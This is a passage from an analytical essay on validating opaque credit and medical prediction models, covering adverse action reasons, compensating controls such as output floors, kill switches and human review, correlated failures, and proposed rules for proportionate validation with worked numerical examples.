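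The duty is easier to meet with a scorecard, but the reasons still depend on which group the lender compares the applicant with. The official commentary on Regulation B allows either all applicants or those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant has missed two payments and uses 90% of a card limit. Each missed payment adds 0.7 to the scorecard's total, and each 10 percentage points of the limit used adds 0.2.

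| Comparison group | Average missed payments | Average share of limit used | Added by missed payments | Added by card balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | 40% | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| Those who only just passed | 1 | 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The main reason is missed payments in one comparison and the card balance in the other, although the formula is completely open. A notice could list both, but with 12 variables the choice of comparison may determine which reasons appear at all.

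The US duty is also narrower than the one Vaassen has in mind. The notice arrives after the refusal, and the lender can simply list "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. European law requires something closer to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit assessment, that a person can ask which procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough of an answer. Publishing the scorecard's weights would therefore not necessarily satisfy the court.

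### Whether explaining is part of validation

Holm (2023) contrasts two views of when doctors may rely on opaque AI. The "Validation View" requires only that the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. The "Explanation View", which Holm defends, also requires that doctors have access to an explanation of why the system produced its output. The contrast treats explanation as separate from validation. That is mostly correct for a bank's duty to give applicants reasons, since the duty is not evidence that the bank's model predicts defaults well.

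But validation means checking that a system is fit for its stated use, and lending to US consumers includes sending accurate notices to declined applicants. The validator should therefore test the notices as well as the predictions. If the bank tells applicants that they would have passed with a card balance below 30% of the limit, the validator can make that change on 1,000 of their applications, score them again and count how many still fail. The bank can then measure how often its explanations are unfaithful, which is Günther and Kasirzadeh's worry. This test shows whether the notices describe the model correctly, not whether the reasons are good or whether an applicant who pays down a card will become a safer borrower.

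Both models should face this test, but the ensemble is more likely to fail it. If the bank cannot find a method that produces accurate reasons, it should not use the ensemble for these loans, even with an AUC of 0.90 and twice as many loans in the accuracy test.

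## When other safeguards can make up for opacity

A bank that cannot read the ensemble's rule can still restrict what the ensemble does. It can cap loan sizes, have a loan officer review refusals, or switch the model off when its scores start to drift. Such a safeguard is a compensating control if a supervisor accepts it in place of a requirement the model cannot meet.

Substituting one safeguard for another is well established in information security. A shop that cannot meet one of the payment card industry's data security rules may use another safeguard instead. The substitute must serve the same purpose as the rule, give a similar level of defence and go beyond what the shop has to do anyway.

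The requirement that an opaque model fails to meet is usually a full review of conceptual soundness, which is meant to find faults before they do harm. A control can replace that review only if it reduces the same risk that understanding the model would have reduced. Suppose the bank worries that a missed payment might improve an applicant's score. Someone reading the scorecard can rule this out. For the ensemble, software could reduce the same risk by scoring every application twice, once as it stands and once with an extra missed payment, and sending a loan officer any case in which the extra missed payment improves the score.

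A $5,000 cap on loans would limit the bank's loss on each bad approval, but it would not make the fault any rarer or help a good applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses. The bank also cannot count its ordinary monitoring of defaults as making up for opacity, since it would monitor the scorecard in the same way.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS, 2025) accepts that some systems for processing images, text or video may be inherently hard to explain, and that human oversight or data management can compensate for this. Whether these safeguards work depends on the fault. If an X-ray classifier has learned to recognise a hospital's tag, removing the tags from the training images fixes the problem. But cleaner data would not have corrected the pneumonia models' mistake about asthma, because the patients' records were accurate.

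### Five kinds of control

Controls can limit a system's use, bound its outputs, check its individual decisions, detect deterioration, or stop the system. The table gives an example of each for the pneumonia case, supposing a hospital had used a neural network with the asthma fault to decide which patients to send home.

| What the control does | Example | Effect on the asthma fault |
|---|---|---|
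| Limits use | The network only provides a second opinion on a readable model | Its score alone sends nobody home |
| Bounds outputs | No asthmatic patient can count as low risk | Prevents the harm, if someone has thought of asthma |
| Checks decisions | A doctor approves each discharge | The doctor probably objects, because doctors know asthma is dangerous |
| Detects deterioration | An alert sounds when the mix of patients changes | None, because the mix has not changed |
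| Stops the system | The hospital switches the network off after too many deaths | Ends the harm after patients have died |

The supervisors' proposals include all five. IAIS suggests that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. Insurers may have little access to the code or training data of systems bought from vendors. For these systems, IAIS suggests mechanical controls on inputs and outputs and a "kill switch" that stops the system under conditions set in advance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose repeated stability tests, some by third parties, and want banks to be ready to withdraw a high-impact model as soon as they find a serious flaw.

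A limit on use works only if people follow it. The Singapore banks described in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) keep inventories that record the purpose, jurisdiction and other conditions for which each AI system is approved. Without such a record, someone could use a model approved for ranking marketing leads to rank loan applicants.

Monitoring outcomes can reveal a fault that nobody predicted, but it is a poor substitute for understanding the system because it often reveals the fault only after harm has been done. In the invented figures used earlier, 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home. If the hospital sent them home and investigated once three of the first 20 had died, it would have a 79% chance of noticing the problem, and at least three patients would already be dead when it did. A doctor reading the asthma rule could have found the same fault before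 anyone died.

IAIS wants a system that is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions to fail safely or pass the case to a person. Its example is a chatbot that tells a customer it is 85% confident and offers a human agent. This helps only if the 85% is accurate. A model can give wrong answers the same rating, so the insurer would have to check how often answers rated 85% are correct.

A stop control also needs a fallback to take over from the stopped system. IAIS asks insurers to plan and regularly test a move to other systems or manual work in case an AI provider fails. The bank's existing scorecard is a suitable replacement for its ensemble, as long as the bank keeps the scorecard up to date.

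### The Basel output floor

Bank capital rules contain a control that bounds a model's output without requiring anyone to understand the model. Regulators weight a bank's assets by risk, and the bank must hold capital of at least 8% of the total, its risk-weighted assets. It can use standard weights set by regulators or, with permission, its own models. The output floor stops the models from reducing the total too far:

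capital requirement = 8% × the larger of (modelled total) and (floor × standardised total)

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets the floor at 72.5%. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models but give no figure, so the 85% below is an illustration. The bank's model calculates its risk-weighted assets as 50, and the standard weights give 100.

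| Floor | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4.0 |
| 72.5% | 72.5 | 5.8 |
| 85% | 85 | 6.8 |

The floor protects depositors and the financial system from a model that greatly understates risk. If the correct figure is 70, either floor fully makes up for the error. If it is 100, the bank is still short of capital by 2.2 with the 72.5% floor and by 1.2 with the 85% floor. The protection is the same whether the understatement comes from an honest mistake, a hidden fault or a bank that built its model to hold less capital.

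The floor penalizes banks whose models are accurate. If 50 is correct, the 85% floor makes the bank hold 70% more capital than it needs, and the bank has less reason to build a good model. It can also take more risk without holding more capital, because most personal loans have the same standard weight of 75%, however likely the borrower is to default. A bank at the 72.5% floor could lend to riskier people until its modelled total rose from 50 to 72.5, and its requirement would stay at 5.8.

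The Basel floor also applies to the bank's total rather than to each model, so it may not affect the opaque model. Suppose mortgages and personal loans each have a standardised total of 100. A readable model puts the mortgages at 100, and the ensemble puts the personal loans at 50. The sum of 150 is above the floor of 145, so the ensemble's 50 stands even if it is badly wrong. In the Basel Committee's example, where the floor raises the total from 76 to 101.5, the model had reduced one class of assets from 32 to 5. To compensate for one model's opacity, a supervisor would need a floor on that model's results, which is closer to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose.

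The capital floor also doesn't change who gets a loan. If the ensemble wrongly refuses people who have recently moved from abroad, the bank could double its capital and still refuse the same people.

Supervisors introduced the floor because of how banks use models in general, and it covers readable models as well as opaque ones. The European Union (2024) says the floor is meant to limit unwarranted variation between banks' models and excessive reductions in capital. Canada has had similar floors since it first allowed internal models in 2008, according to OSFI's *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note*, but the floor is less secure elsewhere. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that its rejection in the United States left the EU with difficult decisions, and *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that the EU was considering reforms by November. A supervisor who approves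 an opaque model because the floor limits the damage would have to reconsider the approval if politicians weakened the floor.

### How many errors a human reviewer catches

Human review is the safeguard people suggest most often. Its value depends on the share of the model's errors that reviewers catch, which few firms measure. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lowers the error rate to 0.8%, while one who catches 20% lowers it only to 1.6%.

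Reviewers also overrule correct decisions. If they do this in 1% of the 9,800 cases that the model got right, they add 98 errors.

| Errors caught | Error rate if the reviewer adds none | Error rate if the reviewer overrules 1% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 2.0% | – |
| 60% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

The reviewer who catches 20% of errors therefore produces worse results than the model alone. To improve on the model, that reviewer would have to overrule fewer than one in 240 correct decisions.

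Measured catch rates can be close to the lower figure. In a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. If a model were wrong 2% of the time, those catch rates would leave error rates of 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.1%.

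This tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it is called automation bias, and explanations may do little to reduce it. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

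Training does not remove the bias either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning when some of a language model's advice was wrong, and about 85% when all of it was right.

Reviewers may do worse in ordinary work than in these experiments, because real errors are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a more accurate model see fewer errors, so they may miss a larger share of them.

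But human review can work when reviewers have information besides the score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff, who also had information from the call, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. A loan officer who sees only the ensemble's result and a list of SHAP values has no separate information to check the result against. The bank could improve the officer's chances of catching errors by asking for a decision before showing the score. In the apartment-price experiments, this approach stopped a visible formula from making people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

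The bank can also measure its officers' catch rate. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. The bank could add 100 applications with deliberately wrong scores to its officers' queue. If the officers caught 60, their true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The bank would have to remove the fake cases before anyone acted on them. It would also have to make them resemble the ensemble's real mistakes, which is difficult when nobody knows what those look like.

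Regulators have become more sceptical of human review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, suggested it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability. One reason to agree is the volume of decisions. If a system made 50,000 decisions a day and each review took 30 seconds, a firm would need 52 people doing nothing else. But accountability doesn't catch errors by itself. It gives managers a reason to pay for controls that do, and a supervisor still has to ask what those controls are.

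In June the FSB consulted on a more graded approach. According to the law firm Freshfields, it described six forms of human oversight, ranging from approving every decision to handling only exceptions, and wanted firms to choose between them partly by how explainable the system is. Industry opinion is divided. At roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026), several participants thought that validation based on understanding a model's inner workings was untenable for increasingly complex AI, and the rise of AI agents put human review in doubt too. A working group described in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) still includes human review, along with adversarial testing and records of decisions, among its ways to deal with poor explainability in generative AI.

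### A simple system that guards a complex one

For some machines, engineers can use a stronger alternative called the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. In this design, a simple component that engineers have verified protects the system from a complex one that they have not verified.

Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct, but cannot prove this for a fast one. The fast program sorts the list first, and the slow one then sorts the result. If the fast program worked, the slow one makes a single quick pass through a list that is already in order. If the fast program failed, the slow one repairs the list. The final list is correct in both cases, as long as the fast program can only rearrange items.

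A machine such as an aircraft or a robot needs a few more steps:

1. Engineers define the states that count as safe.
2. They build a simple controller and work out from which states it can always keep the machine safe.
3. The complex controller runs the machine in normal use.
4. A verified monitor repeatedly checks whether the machine is about to leave the states from which the simple controller could recover. If so, it hands over control.

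Suppose a neural network drives a car at up to 20 metres a second, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If a monitor checks for obstacles ten times a second, the car travels up to 2 metres between checks. A monitor that brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is within 42 metres will therefore stop the car in time, whatever the network outputs. This argument doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Sha's own example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

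This monitor meets the test for a compensating control better than human review does, but only under conditions that many systems don't meet. It needs a reliable measurement of the distance. If another neural network supplies that measurement, safety still depends on an opaque system, in the sensing rather than the driving. The machine also needs a safe fallback, and braking hard on a busy motorway can itself cause a crash.

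Lending has no state that is safe for everyone, so the bank could build only a rough equivalent. It might accept the ensemble's estimate when it is within five percentage points of the scorecard's, and use the scorecard's otherwise. That would stop absurd scores, but if the ensemble were more accurate than the scorecard, much of its advantage would come from applicants on whom the two disagree widely, and the bank would lose that part of the advantage. A narrower margin gives more protection but leaves less reason to use the opaque model.

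### When safeguards fail together

People often justify a set of controls by multiplying failure rates. If the ensemble gives a bad score to 1% of applicants and a second model that checks the scores gets 1% of applicants wrong, both should fail for only one applicant in 10,000. This is correct only if the failures are independent. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(check fails, given that the model has failed)

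The last term can be far higher than the check's average failure rate. Suppose the bank scores a million applicants, and the credit bureau has mistakenly merged 10,000 of their files with strangers' files. Both models use the merged files, so both do badly on those applicants. Within each row of the table, one model's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

| Applicants | Number | Ensemble wrong | Check wrong | Both wrong |
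|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files | 990,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 16 |
| Merged files | 10,000 | 60% | 60% | 3,600 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 3,616 |

Multiplying the average error rates predicts 100 cases in which both models are wrong. The actual number is 36 times as high, even though each model is wrong for only 1% of applicants overall. Similarly, the separately written programs that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested failed together because some inputs were hard for several of them.

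Automation bias creates the same problem in a different way, because the model's mistake itself makes the reviewer more likely to be wrong. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were wrong about 20% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, and about 80% of the time when it was wrong. With a model error rate of 2%, both would therefore fail in about 1.6% of cases. A hospital that used the 20% figure in this calculation would expect only about 0.4%.

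The bank should therefore measure how often a control works when the model has failed, and not rely on the control's average record. It can also make joint failures less likely by basing the control on different information from the model's. A control that uses an applicant's bank statements would have a good chance of detecting that the credit file describes someone else.

Controls at different firms can fail together too. IAIS warns that many insurers may depend on the same AI provider, so one failure could affect them all. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined in November 2026 what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information, and that the Bank warned autonomous AI could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches'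 to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank has also explored kill switches for trading. Stopping is usually safe for one firm, but if 20 large firms with similar switches all stop buying in the same minute, prices may fall further. A supervisor would therefore have to test the switches together.

### Harms that the controls miss

Some harms are too gradual or too spread out for these controls to catch. Suppose the ensemble refuses 33% of applicants from an ethnic minority when a fair model would refuse 30%. With 10,000 such applicants a year, 300 people wrongly lose a loan. Neither a cap on loan size nor a capital floor helps them. A loan officer who reviews 500 of these applications sees 165 refusals instead of 150, each with plausible reasons. A monitor that looks for changes raises no alarm because the model has behaved this way since its first day, so the conditions for switching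 it off are never met.

If the bank recorded ethnicity, it could easily detect the difference, because a gap of three percentage points between groups of 10,000 people is much larger than chance would normally produce. But US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race on a personal loan. They can estimate it from surnames and addresses, with some error, but someone has to decide to check. IAIS and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues both warn that poor explainability can let unlawful patterns or biases go undetected. Reading the model would help if a reviewer noticed, for example, a large weight on postcode. It would help less if the bias came from several inputs that looked harmless on their own, which can also happen in a readable scorecard. The most useful control here is to compare outcomes between groups regularly, for both models.

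Other safeguards also cannot easily replace a duty to explain decisions. A European Banking Authority official quoted in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) wants bankers to always be able to tell customers and regulators how they are using AI. A circuit breaker reduces the damage from a bad model, but a declined applicant still gets no explanation of the decision.

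Opacity matters most for faults that nobody has thought of, and many controls are weakest against those faults. To write an output rule, choose an alarm or set the conditions for a kill switch, someone has to decide in advance what failure would look like. Human review works best on tasks that people can do themselves, such as judging whether a photograph shows a dented car, and worst when the model combines several hundred inputs in a way that no person could check. In those cases the validator also has the least information, because there is no readable rule to examine. IAIS seems to recognise this, since it suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools for explaining a complex one are inadequate.

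Limits on use are the main exception. If the bank tries the ensemble on $5 million of loans, it limits the total harm from every fault, including those nobody has imagined. This protection lasts only while the trial stays small. Once the bank expands to its full $2 billion portfolio, it has to rely on what it learned from the trial, where a fault that affects one applicant in 10,000 may never have appeared.

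## Rules that would make validation proportionate to risk

A bank that expands the ensemble from a $5 million trial to its full $2 billion portfolio must decide how much evidence is enough. Four candidate rules lead to different decisions about the same two credit models.

### The same tests for every model

The simplest rule would hold all models proposed for the same use to the same tests and passing thresholds. The bank would require both the scorecard and the ensemble to achieve an AUC of at least 0.82 and complete 2,995 tests without a wrong-way score, and both would pass. Nobody would have to decide what counts as opaque, and a validator's unease about decision trees would not affect the outcome.

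But equal testing doesn't make the bank equally confident in both models. The scorecard's weight on missed payments rules out wrong-way scores, whereas the ensemble could pass its 2,995 tests and still produce almost 300 of them among 300,000 applicants. Some tests also make sense for only one of the models. The bank should check what the ensemble does when one of its several hundred inputs is missing, but most of these tests can't be run on the scorecard because it has only 12 inputs.

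A better rule would set the required level of confidence and let developers reach it with whatever evidence works. The ensemble would then usually need more testing, except for faults its developer had ruled out by design.

### Barring an opaque model that has an equally good rival

Rudin suggests a possible mandate that would bar a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Under this rule, the bank would use the scorecard. Rudin also suggests that selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising, and that developers of interpretable models could receive a lump sum instead of licence fees.

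The rule is hard to apply when the two models perform about equally well. If they really are equally good, the ensemble will come out slightly ahead on about half of all test samples, so the bank needs a margin, and Rudin doesn't set one. It also matters who has to look for the rival model, because a lender that prefers its ensemble has little reason to build a good scorecard, and Rudin accepts that many organisations lack analysts who could. The term "interpretable" has no fixed definition either. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones with a single constraint, such as a risk that must rise with one variable. A developer could add that constraint to the ensemble and argue that the ban no longer applies.

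Rudin also offers a weaker proposal, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. This seems more workable, because a lender that put little effort into its interpretable model would have the result on record, and a supervisor or competitor could embarrass it by building a better scorecard from the same data. Rudin warns that the full mandate, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning would benefit society.

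### Waiving explainability for clearly better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues start from the opposite position, in which supervisors set explainability standards for important uses and then allow exceptions. A complex model that clearly outperforms simpler ones could get a waiver on these further conditions:

- It falls short of the explainability standard by only a limited amount.
- The supervisor has taken into account how risky the use is.
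- The firm adds enough safeguards.

With an AUC of 0.84, the ensemble gets no waiver, because it is no better than the scorecard. With 0.87 it might.

Supervisors would struggle to judge whether a shortfall is "limited". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note that there is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete. The waiver could also exclude the models with the largest advantage, since these may be the hardest to explain, as with the neural networks that lead recent benchmarks on tabular data.

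The performance condition also doesn't address the risk that explainability was meant to reduce. An AUC of 0.87 doesn't make the ensemble any less likely to misjudge people whose credit files the bureau has merged. Better predictions can be a good reason for the bank to accept that risk, but only the safeguards reduce it.

### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues would leave explainability out of the entry requirements altogether. Their proposal, Verification Coverage, scores the arrangements around a particular use of a model on six components. Each component gets 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

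VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A single zero on a required component therefore blocks the model, regardless of its other scores. An evaluator may publish a weighted average alongside the six separate scores, but not instead of them. The scores below are for an invented bank that has good procedures but has not yet checked whether the reasons it gives declined applicants match what the ensemble does.

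| Component | What the bank needs | Scorecard | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real use stays within the approved purpose | 1 | 1 |
| Verifier strength | A way to check outputs, here later repayment | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan to detect failures and drift | 1 | 1 |
| Accountability clarity | A named party responsible for this use | 1 | 1 |
| Contestability | Applicants can get reasons and appeal | 1 | 0 |
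| Revocation readiness | Set triggers for withdrawal and someone to act on them | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest score | | 1 | 0 |

The ensemble fails because its notices don't give accurate reasons, not because it is opaque. If the bank finds a method that produces accurate reasons, the ensemble passes too.

Konrad and colleagues judge US credit regulation as a whole to be strong on contestability and accountability but weak on monitoring. A declined applicant may receive reasons, but the public usually can't see whether a lender's model is deteriorating or how often appeals succeed.

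Most of the components measure whether a safeguard exists, not how well it works. A model that barely beats guessing could get six ones if its owner had the right procedures. Konrad and colleagues reply that the result should be read alongside measures of capability, and that passing only permits an institution to consider the model. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much testing the ensemble needs. The scoring also involves judgement that the scores don't show. Domain coverage is a share, such as 97% of real use, so somebody has to decide how high it must be to score 1 instead of 0.

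The four rules would treat the ensemble as follows if the best available scorecard stayed at 0.84.

| Rule | Ensemble at 0.84 | Ensemble at 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Same tests | May be used if it passes | May be used if it passes |
| Rudin's mandate | May not be used | May be used |
| Explainability waiver | Gets no waiver | May get one, with safeguards |
| Verification Coverage | Depends on the six components | Depends on the six components |

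### A regulator who can't take in the whole model

None of these rules deals directly with a lender that wants something different from its regulator and can hide the difference in a complicated model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this case mathematically. Their model works in steps:

1. The regulator chooses between two policies. It can restrict lenders to simple formulas that it can read in full, or allow any model whose summary meets its requirements.
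2. The lender studies past borrowers and builds the model that suits it best within the rules.
3. The regulator sees only the summary, which comes from a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables.
4. The lender may use the model if the coefficients in that regression match the ones the regulator chose.

In the version that Blattner and colleagues solve, the lender and the regulator know the same facts about borrowers. The regulator's only disadvantage is that it can't take in the whole model. The lender wants the most accurate predictions on average. The regulator may also want a smaller gap between ethnic groups, or may care mainly about accuracy in a recession. For example, having a home-equity credit line might be a good sign about a borrower in normal times but a bad one in a downturn.

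Suppose three features affect predicted default risk, and the regulator has time to check only one. Each feature is present in half of applicants and unrelated to the others.

| Feature | Effect the lender wants | Effect the regulator wants |
|---|---|---|
| Past default | +12 points | +12 points |
| Home-equity credit line | −2 points | +2 points |
| A complicated pattern in the rest of the file | +10 points | +10 points |

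If the model gets one of these effects wrong by d points, half of the scores are d/2 too high and half are d/2 too low. The regulator's loss is the average squared error, which is therefore d²/4. A simple formula that uses only past default leaves out the credit line, at a loss of 2²/4 = 1, and the complicated pattern, at a loss of 10²/4 = 25. If the regulator allows any model and checks how it treats past default, the lender captures the complicated pattern but gives the credit line the effect it prefers, which is wrong by 4 points, at a loss of 4²/4 = 4. The last column shows the same calculation for a lender that wants −10 points for a credit line and a regulator that wants +10.

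| Regulator's policy | Loss, small disagreement | Loss, large disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula using past default | 26 | 50 |
| Any model, with a check on past default | 4 | 100 |
| Any model, with a check on the credit line | 0 | 0 |

Restricting lenders to simple formulas wastes value when lender and regulator disagree little and a simple formula leaves out a lot. The restriction makes sense when they disagree a lot and the regulator's check doesn't detect it. Blattner and colleagues prove more generally that the regulator does better by allowing complex models whenever a summary captures the disagreement more closely than a simple formula captures the regulator's preferred model.

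The table also shows why the choice of check matters. A general explanation describes as much of the model as possible, so here it would report on past default, which has the largest effect but which the two sides already agree about. A targeted audit examines the credit line, where they disagree. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between ethnic groups, the best variables to check are those that predict an applicant's group, even if they say little about default. The loss falls to zero here only because the whole disagreement is about one variable. In general, an audit misses some of the disagreement, and Blattner and colleagues call targeted regulation a second-best solution.

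Restricting a model's flexibility sometimes creates a conflict. Suppose a hospital and a software vendor agree about how likely each kind of patient is to have a disease, but the vendor's patients are mostly young and the hospital's are mostly old. While a flexible model can be right for both age groups, a crude one has to compromise between them, and the vendor would choose a compromise that suits the young.

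The regulator could skip the audit and punish bad results instead. In a July 2021 draft, Blattner and colleagues explain that this can go wrong because high defaults may come from reckless lending or from an unexpected recession, and the regulator can't easily tell which. A responsible lender that fears punishment may then refuse every risky applicant, including many who would have repaid.

Targeted audits depend on the regulator knowing what the disagreement is about. In the pneumonia project, developers and doctors wanted the same thing, and the asthma pattern was a fault none of them had expected. An audit aimed at ethnic gaps or recessions would probably have missed it. The theory is therefore a good guide for policing conflicts of interest but less useful for finding unintended faults.

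### A test on credit card records

Blattner and colleagues tested the policies on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables, and the simple alternative was a linear formula with five. Each audit also covered five variables. The approval gap is the approval rate for white applicants minus the rate for minority applicants when the lender approves everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The researchers identified minority applicants from names and addresses.

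| Policy | Approval gap, percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Five-variable formula, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable formula, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Boosted trees, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap. The audit raised the error by about 10%, but the audited trees still predicted better than either simple formula.

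In a second test, the regulator cared only about a bad economy. The researchers represented bad economic times with 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all would default in bad times and none in good times. The regulator's error in bad times was 0.1752 with its own simple formula, 0.1564 with a general audit of the trees and 0.1555 with a targeted audit.

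Blattner and colleagues conclude that both sides gain from audited complex models, but in the second test the lender gains only relative to the regulator's simple formula, not relative to one it chooses itself. The lender gave bad times a weight of 20%, and on that weighting its error was about 0.131 with the targeted audit, 0.142 with the regulator's formula and 0.123 with its own. A lender might therefore prefer a light rule that only limits the number of variables.

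The simple formulas were also a weak comparison, because they used five variables and the complex model used 518. Schwartz and colleagues' interpretable models used only ten and performed nearly as well as boosted trees. The comparison with the five-variable formulas is good evidence that an audited complex model can outperform a very crude one, but not that it would outperform the best readable model a lender could build.

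### When opacity suits the people who chose it

Cofone and Strandburg apply the same idea of conflicting interests to disclosure. They treat companies and agencies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, because laws on matters such as discrimination give them public duties. When their interests diverge from the public's, these companies and agencies may put too little effort into designing a system, or concentrate on the errors that others will notice. A lender, for example, sees every default but bears little of the cost when it refuses someone who would have repaid. They may later resist disclosure because it would reveal those design choices.

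Cofone and Strandburg point out that designers may choose an inscrutable method for a job that a transparent one could do nearly as well. They also argue that the owner of an inscrutable model can still disclose useful facts about it, including its training data and what the developers designed it to optimise.

The proposed trigger for closer scrutiny is an error profile, a table of how often a system wrongly grants and wrongly refuses a benefit to each group. Publishing it doesn't reveal the system's formula, so it neither exposes trade secrets nor makes the system easier to game. Suppose that, among people who would repay, the ensemble refuses 20% of recent immigrants and 10% of everyone else, while the scorecard refuses 12% and 11%. The bank would have to justify the ensemble's gap or disclose more about how it built the model. If the figures were reversed, the scorecard would get the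 extra scrutiny.

An advantage of this approach is that it responds to evidence of a problem rather than to the type of model. In lending, though, the most important part of the profile is missing, because the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. A gap also does not prove bad design, because if one group defaults more often, even a model whose probabilities are accurate for both groups will usually refuse more of that group's good borrowers. Cofone and Strandburg allow for this by letting the decision-maker rebut the presumption.

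They are also not very concerned about systems with low error rates in every group, because they think such systems are unlikely to involve serious conflicts of interest. They may be right about that, but a system with low error rates can still have a rare, severe fault.

### Comparing costs

A validator who worries about such a fault can ask whether the model's benefits are worth the risk. Suppose an opaque model predicts as well as a transparent one but saves the bank $2 million a year in running costs. The extra controls it needs cost $0.5 million a year. It also raises the yearly chance of an undetected serious fault from 1% to 3%. The expected gain from choosing it is

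net gain = saving − cost of controls − (rise in the chance of a fault × cost of the fault)

| Cost of the fault | Extra expected loss | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | Gain of $0.5 million |
| $75 million | $1.5 million | Zero |
| $150 million | $3 million | Loss of $1.5 million |

The same opaque model is worth using in one job and not in another. The calculation can also help decide how much testing is worth paying for. Suppose another $0.6 million a year of testing would lower the chance of an undetected fault from 3% to 1.5%. If a fault would cost $150 million, the testing avoids $2.25 million in expected losses and turns the $1.5 million loss into a $0.15 million gain. If a fault would cost $20 million, the testing avoids only $0.3 million, half of what it costs.

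The 3% chance of a fault is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody can measure the chance of a rare fault precisely. If the fault would cost $50 million, the opaque model stops being worthwhile when the true chance is above 4%. A bank that can't rule out a chance that high should not put much trust in an expected gain of $0.5 million.

### Permanent harm and harm to other people

An expected cost is an average, so it is most useful to someone who can survive the bad years. Over 20 years, a 3% yearly chance of a serious fault gives a 46% chance of at least one, compared with 18% for a 1% yearly chance. If a fault costs the bank more than its capital, the bank fails and never collects the later savings that were supposed to offset the loss. If a patient dies, later savings cannot compensate that patient.

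Waiting is also more valuable when harm is permanent. A bank that can reverse the damage can adopt the model, watch what happens and change its mind, but one that can't may do better to run a small trial first. Comparing only "adopt now" with "never adopt" leaves out this option. In the example, a year's delay costs the bank $1.5 million in savings after controls. If the trial lowered the chance of an undetected $150 million fault from 3% to 1%, it would avoid $3 million in expected losses in the first year of full use alone.

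The sum also changes when other people bear the harm. Suppose the bank would pay only a fifth of the cost of a fault and its customers would bear the rest.

| Total cost of the fault | Net result for the bank | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Gain of $1.3 million | Gain of $0.5 million |
| $150 million | Gain of $0.9 million | Loss of $1.5 million |

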